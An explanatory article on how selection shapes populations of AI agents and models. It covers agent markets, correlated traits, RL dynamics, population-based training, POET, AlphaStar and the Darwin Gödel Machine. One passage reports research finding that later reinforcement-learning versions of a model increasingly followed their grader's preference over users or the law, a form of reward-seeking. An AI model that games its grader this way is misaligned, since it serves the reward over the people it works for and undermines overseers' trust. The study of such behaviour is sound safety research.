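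Compared with the control, accuracy was statistically significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower in the token market. Token use was also higher in the accuracy market than in the control (443 against 383), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.21). Selection therefore explains why agents in the accuracy market became more accurate, but the experiment does not establish that selection made them write more.

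The control put about 48 new prompts per run into use, compared with about 19 in the accuracy market, so comparing the two may understate the effect of selection in that market. If the bias does favour elaborate answers, a control with the same turnover as the accuracy market would probably have ended below 67% accuracy and 383 tokens. The token market is easier to interpret because its turnover was almost the same as the control's.

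### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market charged only for length. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, an agent's average accuracy and average token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong within each condition, between 0.78 and 0.82, so selection did not create it. It arises because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps.

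Biologists have a standard way to calculate what happens to one trait when selection acts on another. The geneticist Russell Lande introduced it in 1979 and, as Hereford and colleagues explain, wrote the response to selection as R = Gβ. For token use (t) and accuracy (a), this gives two equations:

R_t = G_tt·β_t + G_ta·β_a

R_a = G_ta·β_t + G_aa·β_a

R is the change in a trait's population average from one generation to the next. The selection gradient β is the change in relative fitness associated with a one-unit increase in a trait when the other trait is held constant. G_tt and G_aa are the heritable variances of the two traits, and G_ta is their heritable covariance, which measures the extent to which offspring inherit the traits together.

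If both traits are measured in standard deviations and are fully heritable, the variances are 1 and the covariance equals the correlation, 0.82. Suppose selection acts only on token use, with β_t = −0.5 and β_a = 0. Token use then falls by 0.5 standard deviations. Although accuracy has no effect on fitness, it falls by 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 standard deviations because it is correlated with token use.

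Using 0.82 for the heritable covariance is a simplification, because it is a correlation between observed traits, which are only partly inherited. For example, the accuracy of an agent that went bankrupt after four questions is based on only four answers, and a rewrite can remove the sentence that made the parent agent concise. A better estimate would compare the token use of parents with the accuracy of the agents copied from them. Pilgrim and colleagues published their prompts, transcripts and data, so other researchers could attempt this. The calculation also covers only one generation, and the response to selection weakens as a population becomes more uniform.

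*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) showed how to estimate the gradients from data by regressing fitness on all the measured traits at once. The coefficient for each trait estimates direct selection on it, with the other measured traits held constant. The method led to decades of field studies of wild populations, which *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews.

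The researchers wrote the token market's payment rule, so they know which trait is under direct selection without running a regression. For agents in commercial use, an observer might have only records of which agents their owners kept and copied. A regression could help separate selection for brief answers from selection for wrong ones. But if the two traits had a correlation of 0.82, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 1.75 times as large as with uncorrelated traits, so the observer would need about three times as much data for the same precision. Traits that nobody measured could still bias the results.

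### Charging for both traits

Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charges for both errors and tokens, but they suggest it as a follow-up. Under the same equations, accuracy would still fall by 0.21 standard deviations if selection also favoured it slightly (β_a = 0.2). Keeping accuracy constant requires β_a = 0.41, and token use then falls by only 0.16 instead of 0.5. A small fine for errors might therefore fail to protect accuracy, and a fine large enough to protect it would eliminate most of the token savings.

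The averages from the two markets give a rough estimate of the fine needed to make accuracy more profitable. A typical agent in the accuracy market's last round makes errors 6% of the time and writes 443 tokens, while one in the token market's last round makes errors 90% of the time and writes 160. The accurate agent uses 283 more tokens per answer but makes 0.84 fewer errors, so if each token costs one unit, it earns more when the fine exceeds about 337 units. With the original fine of 500, the accurate agent would need to be paid about 473 units per answer to break even. Prompts that call for brief but sufficient working might do better than either, and a mixed market could select for them.

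Another option is to weaken the correlation. If the agents had a calculator, they could be both brief and correct, and a charge for tokens would probably reduce accuracy much less. The size of the collapse is therefore specific to this model and task. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of question, and had first adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. Their agents also never traded, communicated or set prices. This kept strategy out of the experiment but made it more like an evolutionary algorithm than a real market.

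The result is most relevant where customers pay for computing time and cannot check the answers. Many real systems do charge for computing time. Where customers check the answers, an agent loses business when it is wrong, so the conditions are more like those of the accuracy market.

### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

Traits can also become more common without anyone replacing an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues examine why some traits spread during this process. The paper is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures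 that change how often a model shows a trait. The researchers verified the framework empirically on different training pipelines and models.

Training a model resembles selection in a population of agents partly because the mathematics is similar. A model that sometimes shows its working and sometimes doesn't can be treated as a population of two behaviours, with the probability of each behaviour in place of its share of the population. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some common learning rules then take the form of the replicator equation, with the value of an action in place of fitness. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for training on problems whose answers a program can check. A correct method can disappear during such training when it is harder to learn than the alternatives, much as founding lineages disappeared in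 the token market.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats training and deployment as one kind of selection. A training loop can carry rewarded instances of a model into the next round, and a customer can give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. The paper represents both by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. This helps identify which action the rewards favour, but it leaves out differences in how traits spread.

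Reinforcement learning differs from replacement by earnings in that the learning algorithm uses the reward to decide how to change the weights. In the market experiment, the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about earnings, so improvement depended on some rewrites happening to be useful and on the agents that used them surviving. Reinforcement learning needs no deaths or copies, and a single model can change completely while it remains in use. If the population consists of whole agents, this is learning within one agent, and it counts as selection only if the behaviours are treated as the population instead.

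A rare trait can also spread at different speeds under the replicator equation and under gradient learning. Suppose a model shows its working with probability p, and doing so raises the reward by Δ. Under the replicator equation, p grows at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ. Under the simplest gradient rule, in which one adjustable number controls p, the growth rate is proportional to p²(1 − p)²Δ, because both the update and its effect on p are small when the behaviour is rare. Growth at p = 50% is about 25 times as fast as at p = 1% under the replicator equation, but about 640 times as fast under the gradient rule. A useful behaviour that the model almost never tries can therefore stay rare for a long time under the gradient rule.

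A model's behaviours also all depend on the same weights. Changing one agent's prompt does not change the other nineteen agents, but an update that makes a behaviour more likely on one task may also make it more likely on others. If so, training on more varied environments with the same amount of compute should favour strategies that work across many of them. Suppose 1,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten environments. A trick that works in only one of them can earn rewards in 100 attempts, while a general strategy can earn them in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick can earn rewards in only ten attempts, while the general strategy can still earn them in all 1,000.

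One such general strategy is reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers cannot read this trait in a prompt, as they could with "Silence is mandatory", so they need indirect tests. In a study summarised in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or the law, preferred something else. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be correct, but reinforcement learning does not appear to produce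 reward-seeking in every case.

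## How does population-based training use selection?

Population-based training (PBT) trains several neural networks on the same task in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. It therefore combines learning with replacement, whereas reinforcement learning can change a single model without replacing anything. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*.

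Population-based training (PBT) tunes hyperparameters, which are settings that a network does not learn. The learning rate, for example, determines how far each update moves the weights. Good values are hard to guess, and the best value often changes during training. Random search, a common alternative, trains many networks with different fixed settings and keeps the best one at the end, while PBT selects many times within a single run.

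### The algorithm

1. **Start.** The learners begin with different random weights and different hyperparameters.
2. **Train.** Each learner updates its weights by gradient descent, using its own hyperparameters.
3. **Evaluate.** Each learner measures its performance, for example as its average score in the last ten games. This score serves as the basis for selection, and it can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves.
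4. **Copy.** A learner in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a learner drawn at random from the top 20%.
5. **Perturb.** The copying learner multiplies each inherited hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and returns to step 2.

The learners need no central coordinator. Each one reads the others' scores from shared storage and checks whether to copy another after enough training, which was 1 to 10 million steps in the game experiments and 2,000 updates in machine translation. In a variant of step 4, a learner compares itself with one random peer and copies it only if the peer's last ten scores are significantly higher in a statistical test. For image generators, the researchers used larger perturbations, with factors of 2.0 and 0.5.

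In these early experiments, PBT beat random search with the same number of learners. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, it raised the best agent's average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level.

### One round with ten learners

In this invented example, ten learners have just evaluated themselves. Learning rates are in units of 0.0001.

| Learner | Score | Learning rate | Action | New learning rate |
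|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 3.0 | Continues | 3.0 |
| B | 79 | 5.0 | Continues | 5.0 |
| C to H | 74, 71, 70, 66, 63, 60 | 1.0 to 10.0 | Continue | Unchanged |
| I | 52 | 0.5 | Copies B, multiplies by 0.8 | 4.0 |
| J | 41 | 20.0 | Copies A, multiplies by 1.2 | 3.6 |

Learner I now has B's weights and J has A's, so the average score rises from 65.8 to 72.6 before any further training. Two of the ten learners were replaced, so turnover is 20%. Each of the top two has a fitness of 2, because it survives and is copied once on average. The middle six have a fitness of 1 and the bottom two have a fitness of 0. The actual number of copies depends on chance, since I and J copy the same parent half the time. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) tested different replacement shares in a later version of the method and found that 25% did slightly better than 10% or 50%.

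Perturbation can lower a typical lineage's learning rate even without selection. One increase and one decrease multiply the rate by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after 50 perturbations, half in each direction, it would be 36% of the original. A falling learning rate in a PBT run therefore does not prove that selection favoured lower values. However, the image generators' learning rates also fell, even though their perturbation factors, 2.0 and 0.5, cancel exactly.

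### Inheriting trained weights

A copy inherits its parent's trained weights, so it does not have to learn the task from the beginning. Computer scientists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Jaderberg and colleagues cite earlier algorithms that also passed on trained weights while evolving hyperparameters.

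This inheritance lets PBT test new hyperparameters on a partly trained network instead of restarting. Each lineage also passes through a sequence of settings, so PBT finds a schedule rather than a single good value. Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents with hyperparameters fixed at their final values from a PBT run, and these agents did worse than agents trained with full PBT.

The researchers illustrate the benefit of copying with a small optimisation problem. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squares of two numbers, which both start at 0.9. One learner can reduce only the first number and the other only the second, so each ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its direction of search, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2, with most of the improvement coming from copying.

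On real tasks, PBT worked best when learners inherited both weights and hyperparameters. In a test with 20 learners on four of the 3D tasks, full PBT averaged 68, compared with 58 for random search. Copying only the weights gave 55, and copying and perturbing only the hyperparameters gave 43.

Because weights and hyperparameters travel together, a learning rate can also spread by hitchhiking with a good strategy that it did nothing to produce.

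### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger population means less training for each learner. For example, 800 GPU-hours can train 8 learners for 100 hours each or 80 learners for 10 hours each. A larger population covers more settings and preserves more variety, but each learner makes less progress.

Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and often poor results, and that 20 to 40 learners were enough for consistent gains. On the Atari game Amidar, increasing the population from ten to 80 raised the score from 1,511 to 3,018 with PBT and from 1,742 to 2,055 with random search. But every learner trained for the same length of time, so the population of 80 used eight times as much compute, and the results do not show how to divide a fixed budget.

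In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), eight learners take turns making updates with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so together they use no more updates than one ordinary learner. On a simulated running task, the population scored 0.98, where 1 is the best result, and a single learner limited to an eighth of the updates scored 0.77. But the paper concludes that the population's overall advantage over ordinary PPO does not require selection. On some tasks, making fewer updates was enough to delay a decline in the ability to learn.

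The evaluation interval involves a similar compromise. A longer interval gives the gaps between learners time to grow, which makes comparisons more reliable, but it also leaves poor learners running for longer. Suppose that one learner is truly 2 points better than another, and that each score is the average of ten games whose results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The worse learner then scores higher 33% of the time. If the operator waits until the gap has grown to 8 points, this falls to 4%. Playing 160 games per evaluation would have the same effect without the wait, but would use compute that could have gone into training.

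### Short-term gains and lost diversity

PBT is greedy because it selects learners by their current scores rather than by how good they will become. For example, lowering the learning rate usually improves performance at once, because smaller updates let the weights settle into the solution they are near. A high learning rate gives worse scores for a while but makes it easier to find a better solution. Frequent selection therefore removes learners with high learning rates before the benefit appears.

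In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) measured how far PBT fell short of a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. PBT lowered the learning rate from the start, and its schedules gave an average accuracy of 71.7%. The hand-tuned schedule kept the rate high for much longer and gave 76.6%.

Copying also reduces diversity. If the ranking in the ten-learner example never changed, the descendants of A and B would hold all ten places after four rounds. In the two 2017 runs whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues published, every final agent descended from one initial agent. That alone is weak evidence of harmful selection, because random drift also leads to a single surviving lineage, and several large lineages had survived for a long time.

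Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. They trained 32 learners to control simulated robots and compared PBT with random search after 50 million and 1 billion steps. They also tested MF-PBT, a repaired version of PBT.

| Task | Random search, 50 million → 1 billion steps | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 → 17,713 | 8,348 → 16,171 | 9,266 → 23,793 |
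| Hopper | 2,437 → 2,498 | 2,542 → 2,519 | 2,579 → 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 → 9,050 | 6,820 → 7,900 | 7,115 → 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 → 5,503 | 4,914 → 5,143 | 5,154 → 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 → 7,005 | 3,822 → 3,870 | 3,852 → 9,545 |

Population-based training (PBT) matched or beat random search on most tasks at 50 million steps, but was behind on four of the five at 1 billion steps. On Walker2D, PBT gained almost nothing in the last 950 million steps. The only difference between the two methods here is that random search never copies or perturbs, so both PBT's early lead and its later deficit come from copying and perturbing.

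The researchers distinguish hyperparameter collapse, in which settings such as the learning rate fall too early, from diversity collapse, in which repeated copying leaves all the learners near the same solution. To separate the two, they fixed every hyperparameter and let the learners copy only weights. PBT could still fall behind learners that never copied, so losing diversity is harmful even without hyperparameter collapse. However, copying weights helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and performance dropped when PBT also tuned hyperparameters. Some of PBT's benefit therefore comes from spreading the results of lucky runs, and tuning hyperparameters can undo that benefit.

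### Repairs for greediness

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, selects some learners by how fast they can improve. It divides the population into groups, one of which runs ordinary PBT. To assess a learner in another group, a separate evaluator copies its weights and trains them with hyperparameters from the next, greedier group. When two networks have similar scores, the method favours the one that improves faster. Successful evaluators pass their weights to the greedier group, so a lineage can train at a high learning rate first and a low one later. FIRE PBT reached 76.5% on ImageNet, almost matching the hand-tuned schedule. It relies on faster improvement predicting a better final result.

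Population-based bandits (PB2), a 2020 version of PBT, replaced random perturbation with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to predict promising settings. This makes better use of a small population, but parents are still chosen on short-term performance. In Doulazmi and colleagues' tests, PB2 matched or beat PBT on most tasks but also fell behind random search in the long run. The comparison is not entirely fair, because PB2 was designed for populations smaller than 32.

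MF-PBT lets some learners train for longer before selection. It divides 32 learners into four groups of eight, which replace their weakest members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A fast group can also import both weights and hyperparameters from a slower one, but a slow group imports only weights from a faster one and combines them with its own best learner's hyperparameters. This stops learning rates that fell too early from spreading to the slow groups.

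MF-PBT scored highest on every task in the table, at both points in training. Ordinary PBT improved with longer intervals, and most of the slower versions beat random search. But the best interval varied by task, from 25 million steps on HalfCheetah to 50 million on Humanoid, so an operator could not have known in advance which to use. Allowing hyperparameters to move freely in both directions made MF-PBT perform worse.

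Another approach is to push learners apart directly. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with eight learners on Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, all the independently trained agents patrolled near the sea floor. Repulsion moved some agents into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best of these operated just below the surface and outscored every independent agent. Diversity can thus improve a population's best agent as well as widen the population's range of behaviour.

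### Use with language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They trained eight copies of a language model in parallel, each on four GPUs, for 66 hours in most experiments, and compared them with eight independent learners that had the same compute.

PBPT, a version of population-based training, copies less readily than the original because test scores for language models are noisy and frequent copying reduces diversity. It compares learners at equal amounts of compute, so that none gains an advantage just by training for longer. Only learners in the bottom quarter can change. If the best score is 80%, such a learner must trail by more than 4 percentage points before it copies another's weights, and by more still if the scores are widely spread. If the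 gap is smaller, it may keep its weights and change only its hyperparameters. A learner that copies weights takes each hyperparameter with equal probability from its own settings or from those of the learner it copied, then mutates some of them.

The table compares scores in the last fifth of training. The "best" learner is the one with the highest score on a separate validation set.

| Test | Average: independent | Average: PBPT | Best: independent | Best: PBPT |
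|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, tuned settings | 75.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Puzzles, poor settings | 40.9% | 76.4% | 45.9% | 76.7% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 49.3% | 60.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| App-based tasks, normal | 77.0% | 84.7% | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| App-based tasks, harder | 56.8% | 63.2% | 68.4% | 64.2% |

PBPT improved the average on every test. Part of that gain comes from replacing weak learners with copies of strong ones, which raises the average even if the best learner is no better. For someone who will use only one model, the comparison between the best learners matters more. PBPT's best learner had a negligible advantage on the puzzles with tuned settings and was worse on the harder app-based tasks. PBPT was most useful when the initial settings were poor, because the independent learners improved at first and then got worse.

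Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that copying accounts for much of the improvement. With poor settings, copying without mutation raised the average puzzle score from 40.9% to 70.1%, and adding mutation raised it to 76.4%. On the mixed reasoning tasks, mutation without copying reached 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for the full method. A repeat of the full experiment gave 59.8%, so that result does not seem to be a fluke. However, none of these tests included random copying of learners as a neutral control.

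Doubling the population to 16 raised the best single test score on the puzzles from 79.4% to 81.0%, but also doubled the compute. In the run with tuned settings, the learning rate rose early and then fell, instead of falling from the start. This is encouraging, but 66 hours may be too short to show a late deficit like the one on the robot tasks.

### Capture the Flag

In most uses of PBT, a learner's score does not depend on what the other learners do. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied PBT to agents that play against one another. They trained 30 agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which teams of two try to capture each other's flag. The agents saw only the screen image and their game points, and the map changed from match to match.

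Fitness depended on Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates skill from wins and losses. For two teams, each made up of two copies of one agent, the estimated probability that agent 1's team wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−2(R₁ − R₂)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are the agents' ratings. At intervals, the system compared each agent with another from the population, and the weaker one copied the stronger if the estimate crossed a threshold of 70%. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but the threshold probably refers to the stronger agent's chance of winning, which reaches 70% with a lead of about 74 rating points.

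Winning is too rare a signal to learn from directly, so each agent also had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to collect these rewards, while selection depended on winning matches. An agent that rewarded itself for something useless could therefore earn a high internal reward and still lose its place in the population. A copy inherited its parent's weights, hyperparameters and internal rewards. Each inherited reward and hyperparameter, except for one hyperparameter, had a 5% chance of increasing or decreasing by 20%.

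Early in training, the agents' internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high. It later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled.

The researchers also trained simpler versions of the agents. An agent that played only against itself and received a reward only for winning learned nothing. With the game's standard points as rewards, it improved but remained below strong human players. A separate test, in which two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents, measured the effect of each further addition:

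| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with standard points | 9 |
| PBT with standard points | 14 |
| PBT with evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

Evolving the rewards therefore helped considerably, but so did the design of the network, which is unrelated to selection. The increase from 9 to 14 is harder to interpret, because moving from self-play to PBT introduced selection but also gave each agent a variety of teammates and opponents, and either could explain the gain.

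According to Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), the full agents surpassed strong human players in *Capture the Flag* after about 180,000 of 450,000 training games. In a later test, agents with a reaction delay of about a quarter of a second still won most games against strong humans, who won 21%. The 2018 paper lists greedy selection and difficulty maintaining diversity among the method's limitations.

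### What "stable" means here

The size of a PBT population is constant by design, and its hyperparameters may converge. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, prove that the average hyperparameters of a very large population move towards the best values at an exponential rate if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough. In their model, the weights have time to settle for each setting before selection acts. The proof therefore does not rule out greediness, which arises when selection acts sooner. In practice, hyperparameters do not always converge. In Xu and colleagues' run with poor initial settings, six learners ended with one training objective and two with another.

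Borghi and colleagues also assume that each learner's fitness depends only on its own weights and hyperparameters, so their result does not show that a population of interacting agents is stable. When agents compete, a strategy that wins now may lose once its opponents change. Elo ratings can hide this because they give each agent a single number. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can have the same rating while the population keeps cycling between them.

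Capture the Flag shows that a strong final agent is not enough evidence that a population is stable. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common towards the end. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of trained agents on one complex map, and after six hours they could win consistently by avoiding the agents' preferred routes. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents were strong on average, but a rival that specialised in beating them could still do so under some conditions. To test whether the population was stable, researchers would have to introduce such rivals while selection continued and see whether they spread.

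## How do open-ended methods keep a population from converging?

In population-based training, repeated copying tends to leave a population of close relatives that all work on the same task. Open-ended methods aim for a population that keeps producing new behaviour that builds on its earlier behaviour. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, similarly defines open-endedness as continued novelty and the retention and elaboration of earlier innovations. Novelty alone is not enough, because an operator who drew every prompt at random would always get new prompts, but none would build on another.

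Selection on a single score tends to make a population converge by removing the differences it acts on. Mutation adds new differences, but greedy selection removes those that would help only later. A coding agent with a new editing tool, for example, may do worse until a later version uses the tool properly. Such intermediate forms, called stepping stones, are hard to recognise in advance, so open-ended methods keep many agents that a ranking by score would remove.

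### Competition within niches

Quality-diversity methods keep the best agent of each kind instead of the best agents overall. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the operator chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds at most one agent. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored agent at random, mutates a copy of it, and measures the copy's score and behaviour. The copy enters the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or the copy outscores the agent already there.

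Suppose an operator sorts arithmetic prompts into cells by the length of their replies, and the best prompts in the short, medium and long cells are 40%, 70% and 94% accurate. A new prompt that gives short replies with 45% accuracy replaces the one in the short cell, although it wouldn't survive a ranking of the whole population. If a rewrite of that prompt then gives medium-length replies with 75% accuracy, it takes over the medium cell, and the short-reply prompt has served as a stepping stone.

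*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight one another. It sorted the programs into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered. When the researchers put all programs in a single cell, so that each competed with all the others, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

Maintaining this diversity weakens selection for the best agent, because every stored agent is equally likely to become a parent. With 100 full cells, the best agent supplies only 1% of the copies. The operator also has to decide which differences to preserve. For example, a grid based on reply length preserves prompts that produce short replies, but it does nothing to preserve prompts that produce polite ones.

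### POET: new tasks for old skills

If a fixed grid fills up, agents can only improve within its cells. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), describes a method that creates new niches as it runs. They tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that crosses obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course has its own neural network that learns to control the robot there. A run starts with flat ground and a random network, and three rules then determine which courses and networks remain.

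1. Admission: a course can produce new ones once its network scores at least 200 on it (a score of 230 counts as solving the course). POET makes up to 512 mutated courses and tries a copy of the parent course's network on each. It rejects courses on which the copy scores below 50 or above 300, because they are too hard or too easy. It ranks the rest by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's settings and those of the five most similar courses, past or present. It then admits the most novel ones, up to a limit, if they still pass the difficulty test after the other active networks have had a try.
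2. Transfer: at regular intervals, POET tries the active networks on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training there. If the best newcomer outscores the resident network, a copy of it takes over the course.
3. Removal: at most 20 courses are active at once. When new ones exceed this cap, POET removes the oldest courses and their networks.

Removal depends on age, not score, so selection acts only through admission and transfer. A skill outlasts the course where it arose only if a copy of the network with that skill has moved to a newer course.

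When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one run with transfer, a network on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright version back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling version after the same amount of training. In each of the three main runs, about half of some 19,000 attempts to replace a resident network succeeded.

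Training directly on POET's hard courses also failed. In five attempts on each of three courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The robots learned to stop in front of obstacles because a fall lost them 100 points. A gradual curriculum aimed directly at the target course did better, but still fell well short on the harder courses.

The comparison with the curriculum favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had already solved. They also gave the curriculum as many training steps as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, which leaves out the steps used on all the other branches. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

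According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up to POET, the original method still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. The original's courses also varied only in a few numerical settings. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas and Hazra (2026) have language models write both the environments and the agents' policies as Python programs, which allows far more variety. One side writes environments that expose weaknesses in the policies, and the other writes policies to overcome them. To prevent forgetting, COvolve combines policies in proportions calculated from the equilibrium of this contest, instead of relying on the latest policy. In tests on driving, mazes and navigation, the environments became progressively more complex.

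### AlphaStar: a league of past opponents

In a competitive game, opponents can supply the new challenges. But an agent that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat older strategies and end up cycling through the same ones, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents to prevent this. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe 12 learning agents with three roles. The league regularly added frozen copies of these agents as opponents, and had almost 900 players by the end.

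| Role | Learners | Opponents | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents, past players, and old opponents that it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current or past | After each saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After a saved copy, with a probability of 25% |

Exploiters look for weaknesses. The league saves a copy of a main exploiter once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. The league then resets the exploiter to a network that imitates human players, so that it can look for a different weakness. The main agents keep playing against the saved copy, so they have to learn to defend against it.

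The league chooses most past opponents by how hard they are to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − x)^p. A larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games, respectively. An opponent that always loses gets no games, but it returns to the draw if the agent starts losing to it.

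In a simplified test, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Playing past opponents mainly prevented forgetting. Agents that played only current versions reached 1,519, almost as high as agents that also played past versions, but their lowest win rate against any earlier version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the agents that also played past versions.

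The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. However, the league's variety of strategies depended partly on human data. All its agents were first trained to imitate human games, and later training kept pulling them back towards human play. Without human data, the rating in the simplified test was only 149.

The league also needed a lot of compute, with 32 specialised processors for each of the 12 learners over 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt league training with fewer resources. A single exploiter training period of AlphaStar's original length then took more than ten days, so the league acquired too few players. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to challenge the main agents.

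### Programs that fight their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* combines a memory of past opponents with quality-diversity selection. Its programs, called warriors, play Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes mutated warriors. MAP-Elites searches for one that does well against all previous champions, and the winner becomes the next champion.

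Selection against a fixed opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-designed ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human designs, but the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. In 96 longer runs with a growing list of opponents, warriors improved against human designs they had never faced. One of the best warriors beat 80% of these designs. Runs with the full history of opponents had 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs with only the latest champion as an opponent.

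The longer runs also converged. Warriors from different runs became more alike in which human designs they did well against, although their source code stayed as varied as before. Behaviour within each run also changed more slowly as the rounds went on. Part of this slowdown comes from the design, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth. A long memory therefore prevents cycling but also makes selection pressures change less. It does not explain why separate runs became more alike. That similarity suggests that one general style of play works well against most opponents. The trend was weak, and the researchers estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

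### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of coding agents

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, but such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of past agents. Each agent's scaffold code evolves around a fixed language model.

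A run starts with one simple agent and produces 80 more, one at a time or a few in parallel. For each new agent, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads a log of a task the parent failed and suggests an improvement, and the parent makes the change in a copy of its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. About half of the new agents qualified.

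The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks that it solves and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has not yet explored much. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children, and two childless agents that solve 40% and 20%. Their chances are 24%, 65% and 11%, so the best agent is not the most likely parent, and even the worst one has a real chance. Only agents with a perfect score are excluded.

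The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
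| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
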